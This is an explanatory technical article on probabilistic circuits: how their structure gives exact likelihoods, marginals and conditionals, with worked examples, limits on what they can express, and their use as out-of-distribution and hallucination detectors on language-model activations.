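# Probabilistic circuits as density estimators, and their use for detecting out-of-distribution neural activations

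## Density estimation and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

A probabilistic circuit is a statistical model built as a network of sums and products. Its leaves hold simple distributions, usually over one variable each, and every other node either multiplies the values it receives or adds them with weights. If the network meets certain structural conditions, a single pass through it gives the exact probability density, under the model, of an input or any part of it. Researchers have used circuits to complete images, to reason with missing data and to flag inputs unlike the training data, on the idea that a low density marks an unfamiliar input. In *Hallucination as an Anomaly*, Nielsen, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to language models. They trained a circuit on the models' internal states and treated a low density as the sign of a hallucination, a fluent but false statement.

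### Density, likelihood and fitting

A model of a die can give each of the six faces a probability, but this doesn't work for a continuous quantity such as length, because the probability that a length is exactly 1.1 metres is zero. A model of a continuous quantity uses a probability density instead. This is a non-negative function with a total area of 1 under its curve, and the area over an interval is the probability that the value falls there. The density at a point is not a probability and can exceed 1. Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck (2020), in *Probabilistic Circuits*, give the example of a Gaussian, or bell curve, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, whose density at 1.1 is about 2.4. Multiplying that density by the width of a narrow interval around 1.1, say 0.02, gives approximately the probability that the value falls in that interval, about 0.05.

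Over many variables densities become astronomically large or small, so practitioners work with logarithms. The log-likelihood of an input is the logarithm of its density under the model. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus that number, so a less expected input has a higher NLL. For a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

NLL(x) = (x − μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ + ½ log 2π.

Only the first term depends on x, and it grows with the squared distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. In the example above, the NLL is about −1.4 at the mean, −0.9 at 1.1 and 11.1 at 1.5, which is five standard deviations from the mean. The negative values are valid and come from densities above 1. A single NLL means little on its own because it depends on the units. Measuring the same lengths in centimetres divides every density by 100 and raises every NLL by about 4.6. NLLs are therefore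 useful for comparing inputs scored by the same model in the same units.

Maximum likelihood fitting chooses the parameters that maximise the product of the densities of all training examples (Sidheekh and Natarajan, 2024, *Building Expressive and Tractable Probabilistic Generative Models*). This is equivalent to minimising the sum of the NLLs. For the Gaussian, the solution can be derived directly with calculus: μ is the average of the data and σ² is the average squared deviation from μ. Larger models usually need many small optimisation steps.

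Maximum likelihood finds the best-fitting distribution in a chosen family, but even that distribution can fit poorly if the family is a bad choice. Suppose half the data lie close to 0 and half close to 10. The best-fitting single Gaussian has its highest density at 5, so a detector built on it would rate 5 as the most familiar value even though no data lie near it.

### Mixtures and independence

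The obvious fix is to use a mixture of two Gaussians. A mixture is a weighted sum of densities whose weights are positive and add up to 1. Choi and colleagues give an example with weights 0.8 and 0.2. At x = 1, the two components have densities of 0.06 and 0.21, and the mixture has a density of 0.09. One can picture each value as drawn from a single component, which is picked at random according to the weights and hidden from the observer.

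Independence makes a joint density over many variables easier to model. Two variables are independent if learning the value of one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. Their joint density is then the product p(x₁, x₂) = p(x₁) · p(x₂), so a model of a thousand independent variables needs only a thousand one-variable densities. But real variables are seldom independent. Neighbouring pixels, for example, tend to have similar colours, and a product of one-variable densities cannot represent this dependence.

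A mixture of products can represent dependence between variables. Suppose a mixture has two components, one with both variables near 0 and the other with both near 10, and the variables are independent within each component. Across the whole mixture they are strongly dependent, since a value of x₁ near 10 makes it almost certain that x₂ is near 10 too. Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, points out that mixtures of fully independent Gaussians can approximate any density given enough components, though the number needed may be impractically large. A circuit keeps the model smaller by nesting mixtures (sum nodes) and independence assumptions (product nodes), so that large components share smaller ones. Two conditions on which variables each node may combine, smoothness and decomposability, ensure that the result is a proper density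 that one can compute exactly.

### What other density models can compute

Probabilistic circuits are an alternative to several better-known families of density estimators, which differ in what they can compute exactly. The quantities of interest include the density of a complete input, marginals (the density of some variables, ignoring the rest), and conditionals (the density of some variables given the values of others).

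- A Gaussian mixture gives all three exactly, and is in fact a circuit with a single sum node.
- A normalizing flow, which reshapes a simple distribution through a chain of invertible functions, gives the exact density of a complete input, but its marginals and conditionals are hard to compute.
- An autoregressive model, which predicts each variable from those before it and multiplies the predictions, also gives an exact density and also struggles with arbitrary marginals and conditionals.
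- A variational autoencoder, which generates data from a hidden code through a neural network, has a well-defined density that nobody can compute exactly; in practice one estimates a lower bound on its logarithm.

Exactness restricts the form of each kind of model. According to *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026), flows must stay invertible and have a manageable formula for how they stretch space, while autoregressive models must fix an order of the variables. Circuits are restricted in their structure, and Peharz concedes that some distributions with a compact description in another kind of model need an exponentially large circuit.

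Other models can also compute an exact density for a complete input, but probabilistic circuits stand out as deep models that also compute exact marginals and conditionals. "Exact" refers to the distribution that the model represents, which may be far from the one that produced the data. ICLR Blogposts' *Probabilistic Circuits for Uncertainty Quantification* promises a move from "approximate guesses of uncertainty" to mathematically guaranteed derivations, but the guarantee applies to the arithmetic, not to how well the model fits the data.

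### Where circuits come from

Research on probabilistic circuits began with Bayesian networks, which are graphs of the direct dependencies between variables. In *A Differential Approach to Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2000, usually cited in its 2003 journal version), Darwiche represented such a network as a polynomial with a term for every joint state of the variables. Thirty yes-or-no variables produce more than a billion terms. Darwiche showed that an arithmetic circuit, a graph of additions and multiplications, can compute the polynomial in time proportional to the size of the circuit, which may be far smaller than the polynomial.

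In *Sum-Product Networks* (2011), Poon and Domingos proposed learning a model directly in an efficiently computable form. They interpreted their sum-product network (SPN) as a compact mixture with exponentially many components, and presented it as a new deep architecture. Related models followed under other names, including cutset networks and probabilistic sentential decision diagrams. In 2020 Choi and colleagues grouped these models under the name "probabilistic circuits", in a manuscript that they never formally published and that their own page still describes as incomplete. That name came into common use, and "SPN" is now the older term for a smooth and decomposable circuit.

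The word "circuit" means something different in interpretability research, where it refers to a part of a trained neural network that carries out some recognisable computation. A probabilistic circuit is a separate model, and one can fit it to a neural network's activations without finding any such part.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Telling them apart matters in practice because neural networks often make confident mistakes on OOD inputs. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (Kirchheim and Ortmeier, 2025) defines a detector as a scoring function with a threshold. The detector flags an input as OOD if its score reaches the threshold. With a density model, the natural score is the negative log-likelihood (NLL).

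Such a detector can err by flagging an in-distribution input or by missing an OOD one. Its false-positive rate is the share of in-distribution inputs it flags, and its detection power, or true-positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The false-positive rate can be set using normal data alone. If the threshold is the NLL that 5% of held-out normal inputs exceed, the detector will flag about 5% of later normal inputs. Measuring detection power, however, requires actual anomalies.

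AUROC, the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate, summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random OOD input scores above a random in-distribution one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC can still hide poor performance at the thresholds that matter. The *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (2026), a cosmology competition, therefore scored entries only at false-positive rates between 0.001 and 0.05, the range in which scientists would take an anomaly seriously.

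F1 measures a detector's performance at one threshold. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged inputs that are OOD) and recall (the true-positive rate), with OOD as the positive class, as in the *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025). Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on how common anomalies are. For example, a detector that catches 90% of anomalies at a 5% false-positive rate has an F1 of about 0.92 on a test set of 500 normal and 500 anomalous inputs. On 990 normal and 10 anomalous inputs, it correctly flags 9 anomalies but raises about 50 false alarms, and its F1 drops to about 0.26.

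In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) recall the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which states that no score has more detection power at a given false-positive rate than the ratio of the OOD density to the in-distribution density. The NLL uses only the in-distribution density. It ranks inputs as well as the ratio does if the OOD density is flat, but otherwise it can rank them poorly, and unfamiliar inputs can even receive higher likelihoods than familiar ones.

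### One input or many, with labels or without

All these measures concern single inputs. Testing whether a whole batch comes from the training distribution is much easier. Suppose NLLs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 and a mean of 100 for familiar inputs and 103 for unfamiliar ones. A single unfamiliar input has a higher NLL than a familiar one only 58% of the time. Averages over batches of 100 independent inputs have a standard deviation of 1, so the unfamiliar batch has the higher average 98% of the time. However, a batch average does not identify which inputs are unfamiliar, and a few anomalies in a large batch may change it too little to be detected. A high success rate on batches is therefore not evidence that a detector could screen inputs one by one.

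Some detectors train only on normal data, while others also train on labelled anomalies. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, compared the two approaches for detecting unsafe inputs to language models. On LLaMA3-8B, their detector trained on safe data alone reached an AUROC of 0.937, against 0.972 for a simple classifier trained with labels. On the much smaller Qwen2-1.5B, the gap was wider, at 0.762 against 0.982. They argue for training without labels because new attacks and new kinds of harm keep appearing, and a classifier fitted to a fixed set of them may miss new ones.

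An "anomaly" detector may be fitted to normal data alone or also trained on labelled anomalies. Nielsen and colleagues train theirs to assign lower density to labelled hallucinations, and they choose the threshold that gives the best F1 on labelled examples. Their results therefore cannot show how well a density fitted to normal data alone would do.

### Activations and the residual stream

For each input, a neural network computes a vector of numbers at every layer, called that layer's activation or hidden state. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector, computes an update and adds it to the vector. In Llama-3-8B, the vector has 4,096 entries. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*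 (2026) subtracts the state after one layer from the state after the next to isolate what the later layer added. Many detectors use only the vector at the last token, where the model can draw on the whole prompt. The detector in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), for example, compares that vector with a reference direction computed from safe prompts.

Activations are more convenient to model than inputs, because prompts vary in length and consist of discrete symbols, while the activation is a vector of fixed length, which suits a density model. The more important reason to use activations is that raw inputs differ in many ways that don't affect their meaning, and a dangerous request may consist entirely of common words. Chen and colleagues build on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that high-level concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, so a difference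 in meaning may appear as a difference in position. Image researchers used the same approach earlier, and Kirchheim and Ortmeier report that most existing OOD detectors look for atypical patterns in a network's internal representations.

A language model is itself an autoregressive density model of text, but the probabilities it assigns to tokens are a poor way to detect hallucinations. Nielsen and colleagues found that a score based on these probabilities did little better than guessing in nearly all their settings.

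Density estimation on activations has its own difficulties. Kirchheim and Ortmeier warn that detectors of this kind may rely on superficial statistical patterns. The network may also have discarded the feature that makes an input unusual, in which case no density model of its activations can recover it. Finally, anomaly detection without labels is hard in thousands of dimensions, which Chen and colleagues give as the reason few have tried it on modern language models.

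## How a circuit's structure makes its likelihood exact

Almost any formula that gives a non-negative number for each vector of 4,096 activations can serve as a density if we divide it by its total over all possible vectors. That total is hard to compute because it is an integral over 4,096 dimensions. Choi and colleagues note that such integrals are in general #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Marginal densities are hard to compute for the same reason, since each is an integral over the ignored variables. A probabilistic circuit avoids this difficulty by meeting two conditions on its wiring, which split the large integral into small ones with known answers.

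### Leaves, sums and products

A probabilistic circuit is a directed acyclic graph, so its arrows never form a loop. Values pass from the leaves at the bottom to a single root at the top, and the root's value is the density of the input. The nodes that feed a given node are its children. There are three kinds of node:

- A leaf L holds a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, and outputs its density at the input, L(x). For a discrete variable it outputs a probability.
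- A sum node S outputs a weighted sum of its children, S(x) = w₁N₁(x) + … + wₖNₖ(x), with non-negative weights that add up to 1.
- A product node P outputs the product of its children, P(x) = N₁(x) · … · Nₖ(x).

A leaf can cover several variables at once, as long as its own integrals are easy. Peharz gives the example of a multivariate Gaussian. Deleting a variable's entries from the mean and covariance matrix gives the marginal over the remaining variables.

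Choi and colleagues also define a circuit recursively, as a leaf, a product of circuits or a weighted sum of circuits. Every node is therefore the root of a smaller circuit, and a fact about circuits can be proved one node at a time.

### Scope, smoothness and decomposability

A node's scope is the set of variables it depends on. A leaf's scope is the set of variables in its distribution. The scope of any other node is the union of its children's scopes, and the root's scope is the full set of variables.

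A circuit is smooth if, at every sum node, all the children have the same scope. It is decomposable if, at every product node, no two children have a variable in common. (Older papers, including that of Poon and Domingos, use the word "completeness" for smoothness.)

Smoothness and decomposability depend only on which variables feed which nodes, not on the weights or leaf parameters. Choi and colleagues illustrate this with two circuits that have the same graph and parameters and differ only in which variable is assigned to each leaf; one circuit meets both conditions and the other meets neither. Training can therefore set the weights of a smooth and decomposable circuit to any permitted values, and inference will remain exact.

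### Why every node is a normalized distribution

In a smooth and decomposable circuit whose leaves are proper distributions, every node is a proper distribution over its scope, meaning that it is never negative and integrates to 1. Nodes are never negative because sums and products of non-negative numbers are non-negative. Peharz proves by induction that they integrate to 1, ordering the nodes so that each comes after its children, which is always possible in a graph without loops. The leaves integrate to 1 by assumption. For any other node, the induction hypothesis is that all the nodes before it integrate to 1.

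If the node is a sum, then

∫ S(x) dx = ∫ Σᵢ wᵢNᵢ(x) dx = Σᵢ wᵢ ∫ Nᵢ(x) dx = Σᵢ wᵢ = 1.

The second step uses the linearity of integration to move the integral inside the weighted sum. The third step requires smoothness because the integral runs over the scope of S, and each child integrates to 1 over those variables only if it has exactly that scope.

If the node is a product of N, which depends on the variables y, and N′, which depends on the variables z, then

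∫∫ N(y) N′(z) dy dz = (∫ N(y) dy) · (∫ N′(z) dz) = 1 · 1 = 1.

N(y) does not depend on z, so it can move outside the integral over z, which splits the integral into a product. This step would fail if the children shared a variable. The same argument applies to products of more than two children, and for discrete variables, sums replace the integrals. The root comes last in the order, so the whole circuit is a normalized density.

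The same two steps work for an integral over any subset of the variables. The integral moves inside each sum node by linearity, and at a product node each variable's integral moves to the one child that contains that variable. The integrals end up at the leaves, where a one-variable leaf contributes 1 if its variable is being integrated out and its usual density otherwise. To compute a marginal, one therefore sets the leaves of the integrated-out variables to 1 and evaluates the circuit as before.

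### A circuit over two binary variables

Let B(x; a) be the probability of x when the value 1 has probability a, so that B(1; a) = a and B(0; a) = 1 − a. Consider the circuit

p(x₁, x₂) = 0.6 · B(x₁; 0.9) · B(x₂; 0.8) + 0.4 · B(x₁; 0.2) · B(x₂; 0.3).

The circuit has four leaves, two product nodes and a sum node at the root. Each product node multiplies a leaf over x₁ by a leaf over x₂, so the circuit is decomposable. Both product nodes have the scope {x₁, x₂}, so the circuit is also smooth. For the input (1, 1), the products are 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.72 and 0.2 · 0.3 = 0.06, and the root gives 0.6 · 0.72 + 0.4 · 0.06 = 0.456. The same calculation gives the likelihoods of the other three inputs.

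| x₁ | x₂ | First weighted product | Second weighted product | p(x₁, x₂) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.432 | 0.024 | 0.456 | 0.785 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.108 | 0.056 | 0.164 | 1.808 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.048 | 0.096 | 0.144 | 1.938 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.224 | 0.236 | 1.444 |

The four probabilities add up to 1, as the proof requires. A detector using this circuit's NLL would rank (0, 1) as the most out-of-distribution input.

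To find the probability that x₁ = 1 whatever the value of x₂, we set both x₂ leaves to 1. The circuit then gives 0.6 · 0.9 · 1 + 0.4 · 0.2 · 1 = 0.62, which matches the sum of the first two rows, 0.456 + 0.164. With two variables, this saves almost no work. With a hundred binary variables, computing a one-variable marginal from the rows would mean adding 2⁹⁹ terms, while the circuit still needs only a single pass.

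A conditional probability is the ratio of a joint probability to a marginal, so p(x₂ = 1 | x₁ = 1) = 0.456 / 0.62 ≈ 0.735. Peharz shows that one can also build a new circuit for the conditional distribution. To do this, one multiplies each weight by the probability its child assigns to the observed value, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here the weights become 0.54 / 0.62 ≈ 0.871 and 0.08 / 0.62 ≈ 0.129, and the new circuit over x₂ gives 0.871 · 0.8 + 0.129 · 0.3 ≈ 0.735 again. Such a circuit is useful for computing many conditional probabilities given the same observation, or for drawing samples to fill in the missing part of an image.

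Without the observation, the probability that x₂ = 1 is only 0.60, so the two variables are dependent, as they can be in any mixture of products. Within each product their covariance is zero, but between the products both averages shift together, from 0.9 and 0.8 to 0.2 and 0.3. The covariance of the whole circuit is

0.6 · (0.9 − 0.62) · (0.8 − 0.60) + 0.4 · (0.2 − 0.62) · (0.3 − 0.60) = 0.084.

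Peharz extends this calculation to circuits of any depth, passing vectors of means and matrices of covariances up the graph instead of single numbers.

### What goes wrong without each condition

Suppose a product node multiplies two leaves over the same variable, B(x; 0.9) · B(x; 0.8). Its value is 0.72 at x = 1 and 0.02 at x = 0, for a total of 0.74. Setting both leaves to 1 gives 1 instead, because this multiplies the leaves' separate totals. That product includes the terms 0.9 · 0.2 and 0.1 · 0.8, which add the extra 0.26 by counting impossible combinations where x is 1 in one leaf and 0 in the other.

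Now take a sum node whose children have different scopes:

0.5 · B(x₁; 0.9) + 0.5 · B(x₁; 0.2) · B(x₂; 0.3).

The first child ignores x₂, so it has the same value whether x₂ is 0 or 1. Its values over the four cases add up to 2, so the total is 0.5 · 2 + 0.5 · 1 = 1.5. Setting the leaves to 1 again gives 1, which this time is too low. If x₂ could be any real number, the true total would be infinite.

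Poon and Domingos prove the general pattern for binary variables: a faulty product makes the pass overcount and a faulty sum makes it undercount. They also give an odd example in which the two errors cancel. Write [x = 1] for a leaf that outputs 1 if x = 1 and 0 otherwise, and consider

½ · [x₁ = 1] · [x₂ = 1] · [x₂ = 0] + ½ · [x₁ = 1].

The first term is always zero, but the pass counts it as ½. The second term's true total is 1, but the pass counts it as ½ too. The answer at the root is therefore correct, although both conditions fail, so the conditions are sufficient for a correct answer at the root but not necessary. In the binary setting, they are necessary for every node to give correct marginals, except that decomposability can be replaced by consistency, a slightly weaker condition that allows a product such as [x = 1] · [x = 1]. Peharz, Gens and colleagues (2016), in *On the Latent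 Variable Interpretation in Sum-Product Networks*, cite proofs that the weaker condition never makes a model exponentially more compact.

A circuit that isn't smooth is easy to repair. In the example above, B(x₂; 0.5) equals 0.5 for both values of x₂, so we can rewrite the first term as 1 · B(x₁; 0.9) · B(x₂; 0.5) without changing its value. Both children now cover both variables. The weights are 1 and 0.5, and dividing them by their total gives a proper circuit with weights 2/3 and 1/3. There is no similarly easy general fix for a product whose children share variables. Dividing by 0.74 would fix the one-variable example, but in a large circuit, finding the right divisor requires computing the original intractable integral.

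Rescaling each sum node's weights separately can change the distribution a deeper circuit represents. Suppose the root gives weight 0.5 to each of two sum nodes, whose own weights add up to 4 and 1. Rescaling each node separately leaves the root's weights at 0.5 and 0.5, although the first child originally supplied four-fifths of the total. The correct weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Peharz describes a procedure that works upwards from the leaves and multiplies the weights above by each factor it removes. It can normalize any smooth and decomposable circuit with a finite, non-zero total without altering the circuit's graph or distribution, so requiring weights to add up to 1 doesn't limit which distributions these circuits can represent.

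### Cost and numerical range

A pass visits the nodes in order and computes each one once, even if several parents use its value. Each edge requires about one multiplication or addition, so the running time is proportional to the number of edges, which is the usual measure of a circuit's size. If each leaf covers one variable, computing a marginal takes as long as computing the density of a complete input, and computing a conditional takes two passes.

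Sharing and nesting let a small circuit represent a very large mixture. The two-variable circuit has six edges. Joining fifty copies of it under one product node, each copy over its own pair of variables, gives a circuit over a hundred variables with 350 edges. Multiplying this circuit out into an ordinary mixture would give 2⁵⁰ components, or about a thousand trillion. Not every distribution has such a compact circuit, however.

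The tutorial slides *Logic & Probabilistic Circuits* (Van den Broeck and Choi, 2023) show a circuit whose log-density for a complete input has a magnitude of about 10,959. Written as a power of ten, the density has an exponent of magnitude about 4,759, while the largest standard double-precision number is about 10³⁰⁸.

Software therefore stores the logarithm of every node's value. Product nodes become additions. A sum node needs the logarithm of a sum, which one can compute safely by first taking out the largest term. If ℓᵢ = log wᵢ + log Nᵢ(x), and m is the largest of the ℓᵢ, then

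log S(x) = m + log Σᵢ exp(ℓᵢ − m).

The largest exponential is now exactly 1, and any that round to zero are too small to change the sum noticeably. For the input (1, 1) in the example, the two terms are −0.839 and −3.730. The formula gives −0.839 + log(1 + e^(−2.891)) ≈ −0.785, the logarithm of 0.456.

### Sum nodes as hidden variables

A variable Z can represent the hidden choice of a mixture component. In the two-variable circuit, Z is 1 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4. The joint probability of Z = k and the input x is wₖNₖ(x). The root sums this over k, which removes Z.

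Bayes' rule then gives the probability that each component produced a given input. The first component has probability 0.432 / 0.456 ≈ 0.95 for (1, 1) and 0.048 / 0.144 ≈ 0.33 for (0, 1). In a deep circuit, every sum node has its own hidden variable, and choosing a value for all of them selects one product of leaves. These products are the components of the very large mixture that the circuit represents compactly. The hidden variables may, but need not, correspond to something real, such as a cluster or a class.

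Poon and Domingos justified this reading by adding explicit leaves for the hidden variables. Peharz, Gens and colleagues found a gap in the argument. For example, the root may be a sum over branches A and B, with the sum node for Z only in A. Adding leaves for Z then puts Z in the scope of A but not of B, so the root is no longer smooth. The model also gives no distribution for Z under branch B.

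They fix this by multiplying B by a "twin" sum node whose children are leaves for Z. The twin outputs 1 when Z is summed out, so the density of the visible variables stays the same. Adding twins justifies the training methods that treat hidden variables as missing data. The twin's weights do affect which joint state of the visible and hidden variables is most probable. The usual algorithm for finding that state leaves the twins out, which is equivalent to putting all of each twin's weight on one value. Peharz and colleagues show that this biases the answer towards shallow branches.

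### Which structure allows which query

Smoothness and decomposability are enough to compute any marginal or conditional, but some other queries need more structure. The table lists the structure that suffices for each query, based mainly on *A Compositional Atlas of Tractable Circuit Operations for Probabilistic Inference* (Vergari, Choi and colleagues, 2021). In the table, p and q are circuits and |p| is the number of edges in p.

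| Query | Structure that suffices | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Smooth, decomposable | One pass |
| Conditional | Smooth, decomposable | Two passes |
| Means and covariances of the variables | Smooth, decomposable | One pass with vectors or matrices |
| Most probable state | Smooth, decomposable, deterministic | One pass up and one down |
| Average NLL of the circuit's own samples (entropy) | Smooth, decomposable, deterministic | Polynomial in \|p\| |
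| Average density of the circuit's own samples | Smooth, structured-decomposable | At most about \|p\|² |
| Product of p and q, ready to integrate | Compatible (both split the variables in the same way) | At most about \|p\| · \|q\| |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q | Compatible, both deterministic | Polynomial in \|p\| and \|q\| |

**The most probable state.** Integration passes through a sum node because an integral is itself a kind of sum. Maximization does not, since the maximum of a sum is generally not the sum of the maxima. It is tempting to replace each sum by a maximum and evaluate the circuit anyway, but this can give the wrong answer. Take

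0.4 · B(x; 0.9) + 0.3 · B(x; 0.1) + 0.3 · B(x; 0.2).

The largest single term is 0.4 · 0.9 = 0.36, at x = 1. But x = 0 has the higher total probability, 0.55 compared with 0.45, because two smaller components both put most of their probability on it.

Determinism rules this out. A circuit is deterministic if, for any complete input, at most one child of each sum node is non-zero. The sum then equals its largest term, and replacing sums by maxima changes nothing. The two-variable circuit is not deterministic, since both of its products are positive for every input, but the same distribution also has a deterministic circuit:

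0.62 · B(x₁; 1) · B(x₂; 0.735) + 0.38 · B(x₁; 0) · B(x₂; 0.379).

Here the first product is zero unless x₁ = 1 and the second is zero unless x₁ = 0. The larger of the two maxima is 0.62 · 0.735 ≈ 0.456, the true probability of (1, 1).

Making a circuit deterministic is trivial for two variables. Peharz, Gens and colleagues point out that finding a circuit's most probable state is NP-hard in general. Vergari and colleagues cite a proof that turning a sum of two circuits into a deterministic one is also NP-hard, so determinism is best built in from the start.

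Determinism also matters for anomaly detection. It is natural to compare an input's NLL with the average NLL of the circuit's own samples, which is the entropy of its distribution. Vergari and colleagues prove that computing this average exactly is coNP-hard for circuits that are not deterministic, so one would normally estimate it from samples, even though each input's NLL is exact.

**Products of circuits.** The average density that a circuit gives to its own samples is the integral of p(x) · p(x), so it requires multiplying the circuit by itself. In the two-variable example each product node splits the variables into {x₁} and {x₂}. Any two of them can therefore be multiplied leaf by leaf, and the result is still decomposable. Pairing the first product with itself gives

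0.6² · (0.9² + 0.1²) · (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.201.

Pairing the second with itself gives 0.063, and the two mixed pairs together give 0.047. The total, 0.311, equals the sum of the squares of the four probabilities in the earlier table.

The method fails when product nodes split the same variables differently. Suppose one node is A(x₁, x₂) · C(x₃) and another is D(x₁) · E(x₂, x₃). Their product links x₁ to x₂ through A and x₂ to x₃ through E, so it no longer factors over separate variables. Structured decomposability prevents this by requiring all product nodes to split the variables according to one shared tree. Multiplying two different circuits requires compatibility, which means that product nodes with the same scope in the two circuits split it in the same way. *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits* (Wang, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2024) describes a structured-decomposable circuit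 as one that is compatible with itself. Vergari and colleagues prove that without compatibility, multiplying two circuits into a decomposable one is #P-hard, even if both circuits are deterministic.

Wang and colleagues note that a deterministic circuit can be multiplied by itself in linear time even if it lacks structured decomposability. Two different children of a sum node are never both non-zero on the same input, so their product is always zero.

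"Moments" can refer to the mean and covariance of the variables or of the densities that the circuit's nodes compute. Computing the variables' moments requires only smoothness and decomposability, but computing the densities' moments involves products of circuits and therefore requires structured decomposability. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the densities' moments to build a statistical test.

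The complexity bounds for products can be pessimistic. Vergari and colleagues ran their algorithms on circuits trained on 20 public datasets. Most runs took less than a second, and the slowest took slightly more than a minute, for a divergence whose final circuit had over 3 million edges. Products were only slightly larger than the larger of the two circuits. However, all of these circuits were deterministic, which removes most of the pairs, so circuits whose components overlap will probably be slower.

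### Cumulative probabilities from the same graph

For continuous variables, one often wants the probability of a region instead of the density at a point. The cumulative distribution function F(x₁, …, xₙ) is the probability that each variable Xᵢ is at most xᵢ. It is the integral of the density over each variable from minus infinity to xᵢ.

The proof of normalization used integrals over the whole range of each variable, but linearity and the splitting of products also hold when each integral stops at a given value, so the integrals again pass down to the leaves. A leaf with density l(t) now outputs the integral of l(t) from minus infinity to x instead of 1. In *Probabilistic Circuits for Cumulative Distribution Functions*, Broadrick, Cao and colleagues (2024) conclude that replacing the leaves of a smooth and decomposable circuit for the density gives a circuit of the same size for F, with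 the same graph and weights.

As an example, write N(x; μ) for a Gaussian density with mean μ and standard deviation 1, and take the circuit

0.6 · N(x₁; 0) · N(x₂; 0) + 0.4 · N(x₁; 2) · N(x₂; 2).

A Gaussian variable falls below its mean plus one standard deviation with probability 0.841, and below its mean minus one standard deviation with probability 0.159. The probability that both variables are at most 1 is therefore 0.6 · 0.841² + 0.4 · 0.159² ≈ 0.435. For an interval from a to b, each leaf outputs its cumulative probability at b minus its cumulative probability at a.

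Broadrick and colleagues also show how to recover the density from F by differentiating at the leaves. Derivatives pass through sums by linearity. At a product node, the product rule normally gives one term per child, but only one child contains the variable in question, so the other terms are zero. This direction requires only decomposability.

A circuit can compute exact probabilities this way only for boxes, which are regions defined by a separate interval for each variable. A detector's false-positive rate is the probability of the set of inputs whose density falls below a threshold, and that set is seldom a box. The rate therefore generally has to be estimated from held-out data or samples.

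### What "exact" covers

"Exact" here means exact for the model's own distribution, with two small reservations. Peharz mentions rounding errors in computer arithmetic, and the cumulative probability of a Gaussian has no elementary formula, although software can compute it very accurately. Neither affects a density score in practice.

A mismatch between the model and the data matters far more, and it appears as a separate term in the score. Write p_model for the circuit's density and p_data for the density of the data. Where both are positive, the score that a detector uses is

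−log p_model(x) = −log p_data(x) + log [p_data(x) / p_model(x)].

Exact inference computes the left-hand side without error. A variational autoencoder's bound may rank inputs differently from the true value, because the gap between the two can vary from input to input. A circuit removes that source of error but does not reduce the last term on the right, which measures how far the model is from the data at x. Peharz describes the consequence of a poor model as "garbage in, garbage out".

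The two-variable circuit shows how large that term can be. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the real data, with (1, 1) and (0, 0) each occurring half the time. The circuit gives (0, 0) an NLL of 1.44 and (1, 0) an NLL of 1.81. Both values are exact, but the NLL of a pattern that never occurs is only 0.37 higher than that of a pattern that makes up half the data. The same graph with different parameters, 0.5 · B(x₁; 1) · B(x₂; 1) + 0.5 · B(x₁; 0) · B(x₂; 0), would fit the data perfectly. The forward pass is equally exact for both sets of parameters, so finding the better model requires comparing them with data.

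## Why high-dimensional activations are hard for a circuit to represent

In the last example, the graph was adequate and only the parameters were wrong. A mixture of enough products can approximate any density, but over thousands of variables, every circuit small enough to store may fit poorly, whatever its parameters. Circuits still have trouble capturing dependencies as data become more complex and higher-dimensional, as Sidheekh and Natarajan write in their review, and part of this difficulty is provable.

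### Distributions without small circuits

Poon and Domingos speculated that every distribution with easy-to-compute marginals has a compact circuit. Martens and Medabalimi refuted this in *On the Expressive Efficiency of Sum Product Networks* (2014) with a distribution over graphs. The distribution has a binary variable for each of the m(m − 1)/2 possible edges between m points, equal to 1 if the edge is present. It is uniform over spanning trees, which are sets of edges that connect all the points without forming a loop. Its marginals are easy to compute because counting the spanning trees that contain some edges and avoid others reduces to computing a determinant. But for m above 20, every smooth and decomposable circuit for this distribution has more than 2^(m/30240) nodes.

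Martens and Medabalimi begin the proof by showing that a circuit with s nodes equals a sum of at most s² products of the form g · h. In each product, g and h are non-negative and depend on separate groups of variables, each containing between a third and two thirds of the total. Non-negative terms cannot cancel, so each product must be zero on every graph that is not a spanning tree.

At least m³/60 triangles have two edges in g's group and one in h's. A graph that contains all three edges of such a triangle has a loop, but neither factor depends on all three. Because the term must be zero on any graph with a loop, it must be zero either whenever g's two edges are both present or whenever h's edge is present. Together, these restrictions leave each term positive on at most a fraction 2^(−m/15120) of the spanning trees, so covering all the trees takes at least 2^(m/15120) terms. Since there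 are at most s² terms, s is at least 2^(m/30240).

Because of the constant, this bound is informative only about growth. With 91 points there are 4,095 variables, about as many as in a Llama-3-8B activation, and the bound is barely above 1 node. It reaches a billion nodes only at around 900,000 points. Martens and Medabalimi expect that a tighter analysis would lower the constant substantially. *Sum-Product-Quotient Networks* (2017) adapts the proof to distributions over triangle-free graphs, again with an exponential bound.

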